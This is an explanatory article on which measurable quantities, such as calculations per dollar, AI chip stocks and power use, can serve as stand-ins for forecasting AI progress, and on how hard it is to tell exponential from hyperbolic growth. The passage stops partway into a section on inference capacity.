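# Candidate quantities for measuring the growth of computation, information and interdependence in forecasts of AI progress

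## What is being measured, and what a good stand-in needs

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by extending a series of past measurements into the future. Its best-known use in computing is Moore's law, which uses the historical rate of improvement in processors as a guide to their future performance. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) would like to do the same for AI progress, or for technical progress in general, but neither can be measured directly. They have to plot a measurable stand-in, such as the speed of computers or the number of scientific papers, and hope that it changes in step with progress.

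Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" require a scale on which an extra unit always means the same amount, as an extra degree Celsius does for temperature. Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI ability has this property. If that is right, every trend line for AI shows a quantity related to ability, and the forecast depends a good deal on which quantity the forecaster picked.

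### A proposal borrowed from physics

In two posts on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer Valentin2026 stated the problem unusually precisely. Valentin2026 thought the technological singularity, a hypothetical moment when technology improves so fast that ordinary forecasting fails, resembled a phase transition, such as water boiling or a heated magnet losing its magnetism. Near the critical temperature, some of a material's properties grow roughly as 1/d^q, where d is the remaining distance to that temperature and q is a fixed positive number called the critical exponent. The formula reaches infinity at d = 0, but a real sample is finite, so the property only becomes very large.

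Let d be the time left before the singularity. Valentin2026 conjectured that three things should grow in the same way: knowledge about the world, the level of technology (counting copies of existing devices as well as new inventions), and the interdependence of people who live far apart. This interdependence corresponds to the distance over which two points in a material noticeably influence each other.

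An analogy is thin support for a forecast, and the second post added a mechanism. Let N be the number of people and S the state of science, and suppose that each grows in proportion to the product of the two:

dN/dt = C₁NS

dS/dt = C₂SN

Dividing one equation by the other shows that N and S rise in a fixed ratio. Once both are large, S is therefore close to (C₂/C₁)N, and the first equation becomes dN/dt = C₂N². Its solution is N = 1/(C₂(T − t)), which reaches infinity at the finite date T. Any power of N above 1 gives a finite T, whereas growth proportional to N is exponential and has no end point. A modest error about the strength of the feedback can thus remove the singularity, and Valentin2026 conceded that extra terms in the equations could also remove it.

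World population did follow such a curve until about 1960, when one published fit put the infinite date in 2026, and then it stopped. Valentin2026 noticed that computers spread at about the time the curve failed, and suggested keeping the equations but replacing the number of people with a broader "science-producing power" to which machines also contribute. If the model is correct in any sense, either this power or science itself should be measurable. The second post offered five candidates:

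- the computing power of humans and computers together, with some conversion factor for the humans
- the number of scientists plus the computing power used for science
- the time that people and computers spend on science
- published papers plus written code
- all available data, including books and the internet

Valentin2026 expected to find figures for processor production and for papers, and wrote "no idea" beside the rest. The conjecture has not gained much support since. Valentin2026's later post, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, relied on an invalid comparison of two fits. After a reader found the error, Valentin2026 added that there was "so far no experimental confirmation". The list of candidates is still useful to someone who rejects the physics, since anyone who extrapolates progress has to choose from a similar list.

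### Units, and two kinds of growth

A few units recur throughout the subject. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of such operations a machine performs per second. The two differ as distance differs from speed: a chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a full day performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and it is also the unit of storage, eight bits to the byte. (A disk full of copies of one photograph holds many stored bits and very little information, so the two uses can come far apart.)

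A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the chips now installed in data centres. A flow is an amount added or used per unit of time, such as the chips sold in a quarter. Sales can fall while the installed stock keeps rising, so a forecaster who mixes the two can report both a slowdown and an expansion in the same industry in the same year.

A quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to double. Something that grows by 41 per cent a year has a doubling time of two years. Forecasters usually plot fast-growing series on a logarithmic scale because they soon run off an ordinary chart. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100.

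Two formulas cover most of the argument about shape. Exponential growth is

y = a·exp(bt)

where a is the starting value and b the growth rate. Its doubling time is 0.693/b and never changes, and on a logarithmic scale it is a straight line. Hyperbolic growth is

y = k/(T − t)

where k sets the size and T is the date at which the formula divides by zero. This is the physicist's power law with q = 1. The value doubles whenever the time left halves, so the doubling time is always half of what remains before T. On a logarithmic scale the curve bends upwards.

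The table shows both for ten periods, with a = 1, b = 0.1, k = 10 and T = 10. Both start at 1 and grow at the same rate at first.

| Period | Exponential | Hyperbola | Periods the hyperbola needs to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.82 | 2.50 | 2.0 |
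| 7 | 2.01 | 3.33 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.00 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value | – |

After three periods the curves differ by only 6 per cent, which is less than the error in many of the series that forecasters use. In practice they are even harder to tell apart, because nobody knows b in advance. An exponential tuned to meet the hyperbola at periods 0 and 5 stays within about 6 per cent of it between those points, but reaches only 4 at period 10, where the hyperbola goes to infinity. Real data on AI present the same problem. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis of figures from the research organisation METR on how long a task AI systems can complete, tried several growth curves and concluded that forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve, while the data provide little basis for choosing one.

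Some candidates can be judged by their mathematical form before fitting a curve. A reader of Valentin2026's first post pointed out that total computing power is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the power of each. If both factors grow exponentially, so does the product, since exp(b₁t) × exp(b₂t) = exp((b₁ + b₂)t). That growth may be very fast, but it doesn't reach infinity at a finite date unless at least one factor grows faster than exponentially. It also matters whether a candidate is a stock or a flow. If a stock follows k/(T − t), the flow that feeds it follows k/(T − t)², so fitting a plain hyperbola to the flow gives the wrong date even though the stock's growth is hyperbolic.

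### Six tests for a candidate

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) repeats five criteria for statistical data from earlier work by Vanston and Vanston: the data should be current, complete, free of hidden bias, soundly gathered and relevant to the outcome. These criteria suit almost any forecast, but a stand-in for AI progress has to meet more specific ones. It needs a long record and a unit that keeps its meaning. It should be possible to observe honestly, not be close to a ceiling, and be hard to inflate with output that is easy to produce. There should also be a reason to expect a link with AI progress.

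The table shows why the record must be long. The number of doublings it covers matters more than the number of years, because the two curves diverge only after the quantity has grown a good deal. If the record has only two points, a hyperbola can always be fitted to it perfectly, because the curve has two free parameters.

A unit keeps its meaning if one more of it amounts to the same thing in 2026 as in 1990. Counts of arithmetic operations meet this test fairly well, although the precision of the numbers has changed. Scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare AI models, meet it poorly. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A 20-point gain means that a model solved 60 more problems, but readers can't tell from the score alone whether its mathematical ability really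 advanced or it gained one new skill that was enough to solve 60 similar problems.

Honest observability means that outsiders can count the quantity and that whoever supplies the figures has little reason to distort them. A few companies hold much of the information forecasters most want. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of how far AI is taking over AI research, but accepts that companies may share some of them only with auditors or governments because the numbers are commercially sensitive. It suggests confidential reporting for, among others, how a company divides its computing power between uses and how much of its research spending goes on capital. Confidential figures can inform policy, but public forecasters cannot check them.

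Percentages have an obvious ceiling. The share of code that AI writes cannot pass 100 per cent, so its curve must flatten as it approaches that figure, however fast the technology is improving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Other limits are physical or social. The human population cannot double every day, and its growth slowed long before biology required it, because people chose to have fewer children.

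A newer worry is that AI makes output easy to produce. Counts of papers or lines of code were informative as long as each unit took a person hours of work. Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI now generates half of the new code at Google. A line count there no longer tracks programmers' labour, and it would rise if the tools just wrote longer code. Quantities that take money and electricity to increase are harder to inflate this way.

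The last test is whether there is a reason to expect the quantity to be connected to AI. A shared upward trend is not enough, since most things that people count in a growing economy increase. Trends in computing power pass this test more easily than most. Sarma and colleagues think these trends have real predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware, and because the performance of AI models has risen with scale in a regular way. A connection can also stop holding over time. The National Research Council warned that extrapolation becomes unreliable when the forces behind a trend change substantially, and according to Valentin2026, this happened to population once machines began to do the calculating.

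No candidate does well on all six tests, and those that do well on some often do badly on others. For example, published papers have a record going back centuries, anyone can count them, and their number has no obvious upper limit, but a language model can now draft one in minutes and their connection with AI progress is loose. The computing power that AI companies devote to their own research is closely connected with AI progress and expensive to inflate, but its record is mostly private and covers only a few years, which gives too few data points to tell an exponential from a hyperbola.

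### The danger of choosing afterwards

One response is to follow several quantities at once. Chan and colleagues argue that different measures can make up for each other's weaknesses, and the RAND study agrees. This works only if the forecaster reports every quantity followed. Valentin2026 warned in the first post that, when data for each quantity is limited and we are free to invent more quantities, "we can easily get a power law simply by cherry-picking."

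Plotting each of the five candidates as a stock and as a flow, from each of three starting years, gives 30 curves. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of looking hyperbolic by luck, the chance that at least one would is 79 per cent. The curves overlap, so the true figure is lower, but the conversion factor between brains and computers can also be adjusted, and Valentin2026 proposed choosing whichever value fitted best.

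*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from early 2026, applied this procedure to five series: scores on the MMLU benchmark, the amount of AI output a dollar buys, the gaps between major model releases, the share of code written by an AI assistant, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. The author fitted a hyperbola to each series, varying the date T to look for a finite date that gave the best fit. Only the paper count had such a date, in 2034. Straight lines fitted the other four better. The author reported all five results and concluded that human excitement about AI was what was accelerating. If the post had shown only the paper count, readers would have seen a good fit and a precise date, based on a quantity that does poorly on at least two of the six tests.

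Searching for a regular series is sometimes reasonable. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) does so deliberately, for technologies that lack a suitable measure of performance, and finds a quantity for small arms that has grown faster than exponentially since at least 1200, a far longer record than any in AI. But the researchers chose the quantity because it behaved regularly, so its regularity before they chose it is weak evidence of a law. Observations made afterwards are a fairer test. The same applies to any curve picked from Valentin2026's list.

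## Calculations per second and per dollar

The longest data series on computing record how fast the best machines of each period could calculate, or how much calculation a dollar bought. They go back to the nineteenth century, when clerks did most calculations by hand.

Moore's law is a related measure, but it counts transistors rather than calculations. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors in a given area of chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. More transistors usually mean more calculations per dollar, but one measure can stall while another keeps growing. Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, point out that processors' clock speed, the rate at which a chip takes its basic steps, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Transistors per chip kept increasing because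 manufacturers put several processors on each chip, and calculations per dollar kept rising too. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, argues that Moore was "lucky" because he had unknowingly extended a trend in calculating performance that was already about fifty years old.

### One scale from pencils to microprocessors

Measuring calculation over the long run requires a single scale for clerks, adding machines and personal computers. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) applies such a scale to 253 devices. One unit is roughly the computing power of a person with a pencil who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds.

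No single task suits every device, so Nordhaus linked several measures. For machines built before about 1944, he used the time they took to add. For early electronic computers, he used formulas that combine calculating time, memory and the length of the numbers handled. For later machines he used ratings in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and for the newest, scores on standard suites of programs. He converted between the measures using reference machines with known ratings. He calculated cost as the yearly expense of owning a machine plus an estimate for running it.

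Between 1850 and 2006 computing power rose about 2 trillion times, and computing power per dollar, after inflation, about 7 trillion times. Nearly all of this came after a break in the trend that Nordhaus places around 1944. His regression gives a separate rate of price decline for each later decade, which converts into these doubling times:

| Period | Years for calculation per dollar to double |
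|---|---|
| before 1945 | no clear trend |
| 1945–55 | 1.5 |
| 1955–65 | 1.6 |
| 1965–75 | 1.9 |
| 1975–85 | 3.2 |
| 1985–95 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 |

Progress slowed for three decades after the Second World War, then sped up sharply, then eased a little. Nordhaus could not explain the postwar slowdown. It is evidence against hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time always shrinks.

A chained series like this can drift, since each join may add a small error. To check for this, Nordhaus had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer carry out a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It was 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation, compared with 410 billion in the chained index, a close match after so many joins. But the check covers only arithmetic, and by 2000 the standard suite included chess, face recognition and quantum chromodynamics. No clerk could have done those jobs at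 any realistic price, so there is no reliable figure for how far their cost has fallen since 1850. Nordhaus thinks that the index therefore understates progress, if anything. The suites also do not account for how much each task matters to users. Two of them, run on the same 30 machines over the same eleven months, gave improvement rates of 24 and 38 per cent a year.

The series is also weak at its early end, where estimates for some machines from before 1945 differ by a factor of three, partly because their speed depended heavily on the operator. In a Tokyo contest in 1946, an abacus champion added 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan took 120 seconds. Japanese licensing standards suggest that an ordinary abacus user was only about 10 per cent faster than someone with a pencil. Errors of this size hardly matter beside a trillionfold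 rise, but they make it hard to tell whether growth before 1940 was 1 or 3 per cent a year.

### Six series of records

Koh and Magee's *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, a pair of papers from 2006 and 2008, extended the approach to three functions of information technology: storing, moving and transforming information. They measured each function by how much the technology delivers for a given input, regardless of the device. Punched cards, tape and optical disks can then share one curve, and mechanical calculators can share another with valve, transistor and chip-based computers. Koh and Magee concluded that all the series grew exponentially, at rates between 19 and 37 per cent a year. The rates for energy technologies were 3 to 13 per cent.

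Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, reanalyzed the same data and disagreed about the shape of the growth curve. They used six measures: storage per unit of volume and per dollar, bandwidth and its cost-effectiveness over distance, and calculations per second in total and per dollar. Five of the six series start in the nineteenth century. Like Koh and Magee, they kept only observations that were better than every earlier one.

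An ordinary straight-line regression on a logarithmic scale assumes exponential growth from the outset. Nagy and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

α and β set the level and pace of growth, and λ sets the shape of the curve. As λ approaches 0, growth becomes exponential. A positive λ gives slower than exponential growth, and a negative λ makes the curve reach infinity in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β. With λ = −1, the curve is the hyperbola k/(T − t). The doubling time implied by the current growth rate changes by 0.693λ years every year, so λ = −0.1 would shorten it by about seven years over a century.

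They also dropped the usual assumption that errors are independent. Machines built a few years apart share much of their technology, so when one record is above the trend, records from nearby years tend to be above it too. A regression that treats each record as separate evidence will produce estimates that look more certain than they are. In their model, the correlation between two errors decays exponentially with the number of years between them.

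In all six series, λ was negative by a statistically significant amount, so the plain exponential failed and doubling times had shrunk. The margins of error on the implied blow-up dates were so wide that Nagy and colleagues considered the dates useless for timing anything.

### Rival curves

Rejecting the exponential doesn't establish the hyperbola, and the same paper tested two other candidates. One was a piecewise exponential, made of two exponentials that meet at a year selected by computer. The other was the double exponential favoured by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which the growth rate grows exponentially.

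Kurzweil derives this curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book on the singularity. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Suppose that V is proportional to W and that knowledge grows in proportion to V. Then dW/dt is proportional to W, which gives ordinary exponential growth. Now let the resources devoted to computing, N, multiply the effect, and let N grow exponentially by itself:

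dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃·exp(c₄t)·W

The solution is W = W₀·exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·exp(c₄t)), where W₀ sets the scale. W grows as a double exponential but is finite at every date. Unlike in Valentin2026's equations, N grows at a fixed rate regardless of knowledge. Kurzweil knew that stronger feedback would produce a mathematical singularity, but rejected it because infinite knowledge is "hard to imagine" in a world of finite matter and energy. Those limits are a good reason to expect a curve with a singularity to fail eventually, but they give little help in deciding which curve fits best before then.

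To compare the curves, Nagy and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each adjustable number:

BIC = ln(number of data points) × (number of parameters) − 2 × (log-likelihood)

A lower score is better. With 40 data points, for example, each extra parameter adds 3.7 to the score, so it helps only if the better fit lowers the score by more than that. Counting those for the errors, the piecewise exponential has six parameters, and the hyperbola and the double exponential have five each. Despite its extra parameter, the piecewise exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, all except bandwidth. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. The gaps were too small to rank the three with any confidence.

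This near-tie matters because the same data fit either a great change in the future or one during the Second World War, with steady exponential growth ever since. *The singularity as a phase transition* (Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, 2011) compares technological progress with a phase transition, as Valentin2026 did, and argues that a hyperbola is a sign that the present mode of growth must end before the blow-up date, not a forecast of infinite performance. On the piecewise reading, the change of regime has already happened. For calculations per dollar, Nordhaus's break around 1944 is an obvious candidate, since electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones at about that time.

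Nagy and colleagues distrust the piecewise curve as a forecasting tool because, if there have been two trends, there could be a third. They are right that the curve does not show when the next break will come, but neither does a hyperbola when nobody can estimate the date at which it goes to infinity.

### What happens when only records count

The record-only rule is practical because it requires data only on the best machines, and nobody has data on every machine ever built. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) also defines long-term improvement by record-breaking points and treats the resulting trends as exponential.

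However, a series that includes only new records can never fall. Muehlhauser and Rieber describe how hard drive prices rose after floods in Thailand in October 2011. A record series for storage per dollar would have had no new points for a while. Such a gap has less weight in a regression than a run of flat observations would. One exaggerated figure can also exclude genuine later records until one exceeds it.

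The best of a large sample is usually better than the best of a small one, so a record series can also rise only because more machines were built or more of their specifications survived. If performance is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the best of 100 machines will on average be about 1.3 standard deviations higher than the best of five. If one standard deviation is a factor of two, this raises the record by a factor of about 2.5. That is negligible against a trillionfold rise over a century, but over five years it could be mistaken for a change in the trend.

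A better test of the accelerating curves is what happened after they were fitted. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a comparison of several such series that its authors later updated, puts the long-run rate since the 1940s at a tenfold gain in MIPS per dollar about every five years. From 2011 to 2017 the cheapest hardware improved much more slowly, on course for a tenfold gain in FLOP/s per dollar every 10 to 16 years. That is a doubling time of three to five years, several times longer than Nordhaus's for the 1990s. The unit differs, and FLOP/s per dollar had grown more slowly than MIPS per dollar in earlier decades as well, but a switch of unit is unlikely to account for all of it. (The long-run series also agree with one another less impressively than they appear to, since two of the four that AI Impacts examined rest on the same older data set.)

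### AI chips since 2023

The research organisation Epoch AI has updated the measure for the chips that AI companies buy. For each quarter of 2023, 2024 and 2025, it divides the combined performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The series covers 24 kinds of chip.

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by bit width, the number of bits each number takes up. AI developers have moved to shorter numbers, which chips process faster, and counting operations alone would make each such move look like progress. Under Epoch's rule, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers gets the same score for both. The computer scientist Jim Gray also multiplied operations by bits in *What Next?* (1999), and found doubling times of seven years, then 2.3 years, then one year.

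Multiplying operations per second by bit width only partly makes different kinds of operations comparable. A commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post that extended Kurzweil's curve, reported that one Nvidia graphics card performs about 82 trillion general-purpose operations per second on 32-bit numbers, and 661 trillion on 8-bit numbers in circuits built for multiplying matrices. The second figure is eight times the first, and still twice as large after each is multiplied by its bit width, because the specialised circuits do more work for their size but can do fewer kinds of it. Nordhaus's problem with changing tasks therefore applies to some extent even within a single chip.

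On this measure, the average dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. Epoch's fitted trend is growth of 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Performance per dollar grew about 6 per cent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

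When a series is shaped like a step, the choice of start and end dates can produce almost any growth rate. Epoch publishes spending and performance per dollar for each group of chips, and I weight performance per dollar by spending to get the average for each quarter. The table shows this average relative to an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of the previous generation, at its 2025 price. The annual growth rate is (end ÷ start)^(1/years) − 1.

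| From | To | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | Q2 2024 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 5% |
| Q1 2023 | Q4 2024 | 0.92 | 1.29 | 21% |
| Q1 2023 | Q4 2025 | 0.92 | 2.32 | 40% |
| Q2 2024 | Q4 2025 | 0.98 | 2.32 | 78% |
| Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | 1.03 | 2.27 | 119% |
| Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | 2.27 | 2.32 | 10% |

Over five years, the first rate in the table would produce an improvement of 28 per cent, and the fifth would produce one of about fiftyfold. Even over the full period, the rate is 40 per cent if calculated from the two end points and 49 per cent if calculated from a line through all twelve quarters. Epoch's confidence interval reflects the scatter of the quarters around one line, so it doesn't account for the choice of window, and most of the rates in the table fall outside the interval.

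It is fairer to compare two chip generations at the same stage. By Epoch's figures, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016. That is growth of 49 per cent a year over nine years, which supports the headline rate better than the three-year record alone.

The record-only rule would show no growth over the period in which the average more than doubled. The most cost-effective chip in Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e, first appears in the third quarter of 2024, and no chip had beaten it by the end of 2025. Part of its lead comes from how Epoch prices the chips. Google doesn't sell most of its TPU v6e chips, so Epoch prices them at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's large profit margin. If Nvidia halved its prices, performance per dollar would rise sharply with no improvement in the chips.

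The formula for Kurzweil's curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025. Even that generously priced TPU delivers only about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations per second for the same money, roughly a hundredth as much. Inflation explains less than a factor of two of the difference. The 2023 post argued that forecasters should take the accelerating curve seriously because it predicted a gain of about a thousandfold by 2030, compared with about tenfold for an ordinary exponential. At 49 per cent a year, the gain over those seven years would be about sixteenfold.

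Calculation per dollar has three strengths as a basis for a trend: it has the longest record of any candidate connected with computers, its unit has changed less than most, and nobody can inflate it merely by producing more of something. The evidence since 2000 favours exponential growth at an uneven rate over any curve whose growth rate keeps rising.

Calculations per dollar leaves out how many dollars people spend, which is its main limitation. From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data rose about 2.5 times, while quarterly spending rose about 16 times, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion. The computing power sold each quarter therefore rose about 40 times, and on a logarithmic scale the gain in performance per dollar accounts for only a quarter of that growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar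 is now growing 1.49 times a year, compared with 2.5 times for the computing power of newly sold chips and 5 times for the computation used to train the largest language models.

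## The world's stock of AI chips and what it can deliver

Counting AI chips captures the effect of spending, which the number of calculations per dollar leaves out. Most chipmakers don't publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI infers the numbers, mainly from financial reports. Its open database, *AI Chip Sales*, gives estimated sales by chip model and quarter. It covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from the end of that year, and most other large makers from 2024.

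### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, the largest seller, is the easiest case because it reports its revenue from AI chips and servers every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate the number of chips sold by splitting this revenue between chip models, based on what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and dividing each part by an estimated average price. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, the revenue was $102.3 billion, equivalent to sales of about 3.7 million H100s at $28,000 each.

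The model can also be checked against figures from Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.5 million, about 8 per cent too high for Hopper and 15 per cent too low for Blackwell. Errors of this size are tolerable in a quantity that more than doubles every year.

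Estimating Google's stock takes more guesswork. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. In 2024 Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips and networking equipment, and its executives said custom AI chips made up 65 to 70 per cent of that. Epoch AI subtracts spending by Meta, the other main customer, and estimates that Google spent $7 billion to $7.5 billion. To convert this into a number of chips, it estimates a price per chip from the cost of the silicon, memory and packaging, plus a profit margin for Broadcom of around 60 per cent. Google does not publish a total to compare with the result.

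Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon, which show how wrong such estimates can be. In January 2026 Epoch estimated, partly from the size of two data centres, that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The correction lowers the estimate of the world's AI computing power by only about 4 per cent, because a Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the computing power of an H100 and Nvidia's chips make up over 60 per cent of the total.

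The Huawei figures come entirely from outside estimates, which vary widely. For 2025, two analyst firms estimated 700,000 and 805,000 chips, while the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000. Epoch uses 800,000. The AMD figures depend heavily on one disclosure, that the company's AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. Makers missing from the database probably account for less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

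These errors affect the estimated size of the stock more than its estimated growth. If Epoch overstated Huawei's sales by the same factor every year, its estimate of Huawei's growth rate would still be right.

### A common unit

The database converts chips to H100-equivalents so that Huawei's can be added to Nvidia's. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵. Google's TPU v7 has a peak about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers worldwide had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which could perform about 4 × 10²² operations per second if every chip ran at its peak.

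Counting chips can give a different growth rate from measuring their computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Because the newer chips were more powerful, the computing power of the shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

### How the window changes the growth rate

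In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By November it was reporting 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. All three rates describe the computing power of chips sold per quarter, and they differ mainly because they cover different periods. Growth was exceptional in 2023 because ChatGPT had just created a rush for chips and Nvidia had a new chip on sale.

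Over five years, growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies the quantity by 391, and growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies it by 98. A forecaster who assumed that growth would continue at its 2023 rate would get a factor of almost 7,800.

The database's growing coverage is a further complication. The table shows the sum of Epoch's January estimates for the third quarter of each year, in H100-equivalents, and the growth from the same quarter a year earlier.

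| Third quarter | All makers in the data | Growth | Nvidia alone | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | – | 74,000 | – |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 5.3× | 343,000 | 4.6× |
| 2024 | 1,361,000 | 3.5× | 832,000 | 2.4× |
| 2025 | 3,892,000 | 2.9× | 2,373,000 | 2.9× |

Growth in the total appears to slow steadily, but Nvidia's sales slowed sharply and then picked up. Amazon, AMD and Huawei enter the data only in 2024, so some of that year's growth comes from counting more companies. Epoch AI considers the effect on its estimate of 3.3 times a year minimal, and over the whole period it is small. Between the second quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, growth was 3.4 times a year for all makers and 3.2 for Nvidia and Google alone. The added companies matter much more for judging whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were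 not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Total computing power is the first candidate on Valentin2026's list. In this series the doubling time lengthened from less than five months in 2023 to nine months since 2024, whereas hyperbolic growth requires it to shorten. However, the record is short, and one unusual year dominates it.

### Stock and flow

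Epoch AI's January page described its result as growth in "total available computing capacity", but its trend line showed growth in quarterly sales. The stock of chips and sales can grow at different rates for years.

Suppose sales start at one unit and multiply by exactly 2.5 each year. The table shows how the stock changes if there are no chips to begin with, and if there are already ten units of older ones.

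| Year | Sold | Stock, from nothing | Growth | Stock, from ten units | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 11 | 1.1× |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5× | 13.5 | 1.2× |
| 3 | 6.25 | 9.75 | 2.8× | 19.75 | 1.5× |
| 4 | 15.6 | 25.4 | 2.6× | 35.4 | 1.8× |

The stock's growth seems to slow down in the first case and speed up in the second, where the doubling time shrinks, but the growth rate of sales hasn't changed in either. Both stocks will eventually grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, once recent sales make up most of the total.

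Real chips are now fairly close to that point. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the stock roughly tripled in 2025, while new capacity was 2.7 times the previous year's. The database leaves out chips sold before 2022, which inflates early stock growth, as in the first case.

The database also does not subtract chips that wear out or that owners retire. This makes little difference for now. Chips sold in 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so scrapping all of them would have reduced the total at the end of 2025 by only 8 per cent. If sales levelled off, retirements would soon have a large effect on the total.

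### Power as a measure

Electrical power is an alternative to operations per second as a measure of AI hardware. A watt means the same thing every year, and companies sometimes disclose power when they won't disclose chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that the chips in the database totalled more than 15 million H100-equivalents and would together draw over 10 gigawatts (GW), about twice New York City's average consumption. The power figure is the sum of the chips' maximum ratings. Including servers, cooling and other equipment, a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips alone.

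OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, and Epoch AI has converted it into computing power:

| End of year | Power (GW) | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,700,000 | 1,100 |

Computing power roughly quadrupled each year while electrical power use roughly tripled, because chips became more efficient. Nvidia's A100, its main AI chip before the H100, uses 400 watts to deliver about a third of an H100-equivalent, while a B200 from the Blackwell generation uses 1,200 watts to deliver two and a half. That is about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent for the A100 and 475 for the B200.

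The number of H100-equivalents is calculated from the power figures and an assumed mix of chips, so the two columns are not independent evidence. A wrong guess about the mix would change the fourfold growth but not the threefold growth. A separate estimate for 2025, based on OpenAI's reported $16 billion bill for cloud computing, was broadly similar.

### Capacity to run models

Peak operations per second are also a poor guide to how much work the chips can do when they run a finished model, which developers call inference. The reason is memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training.)

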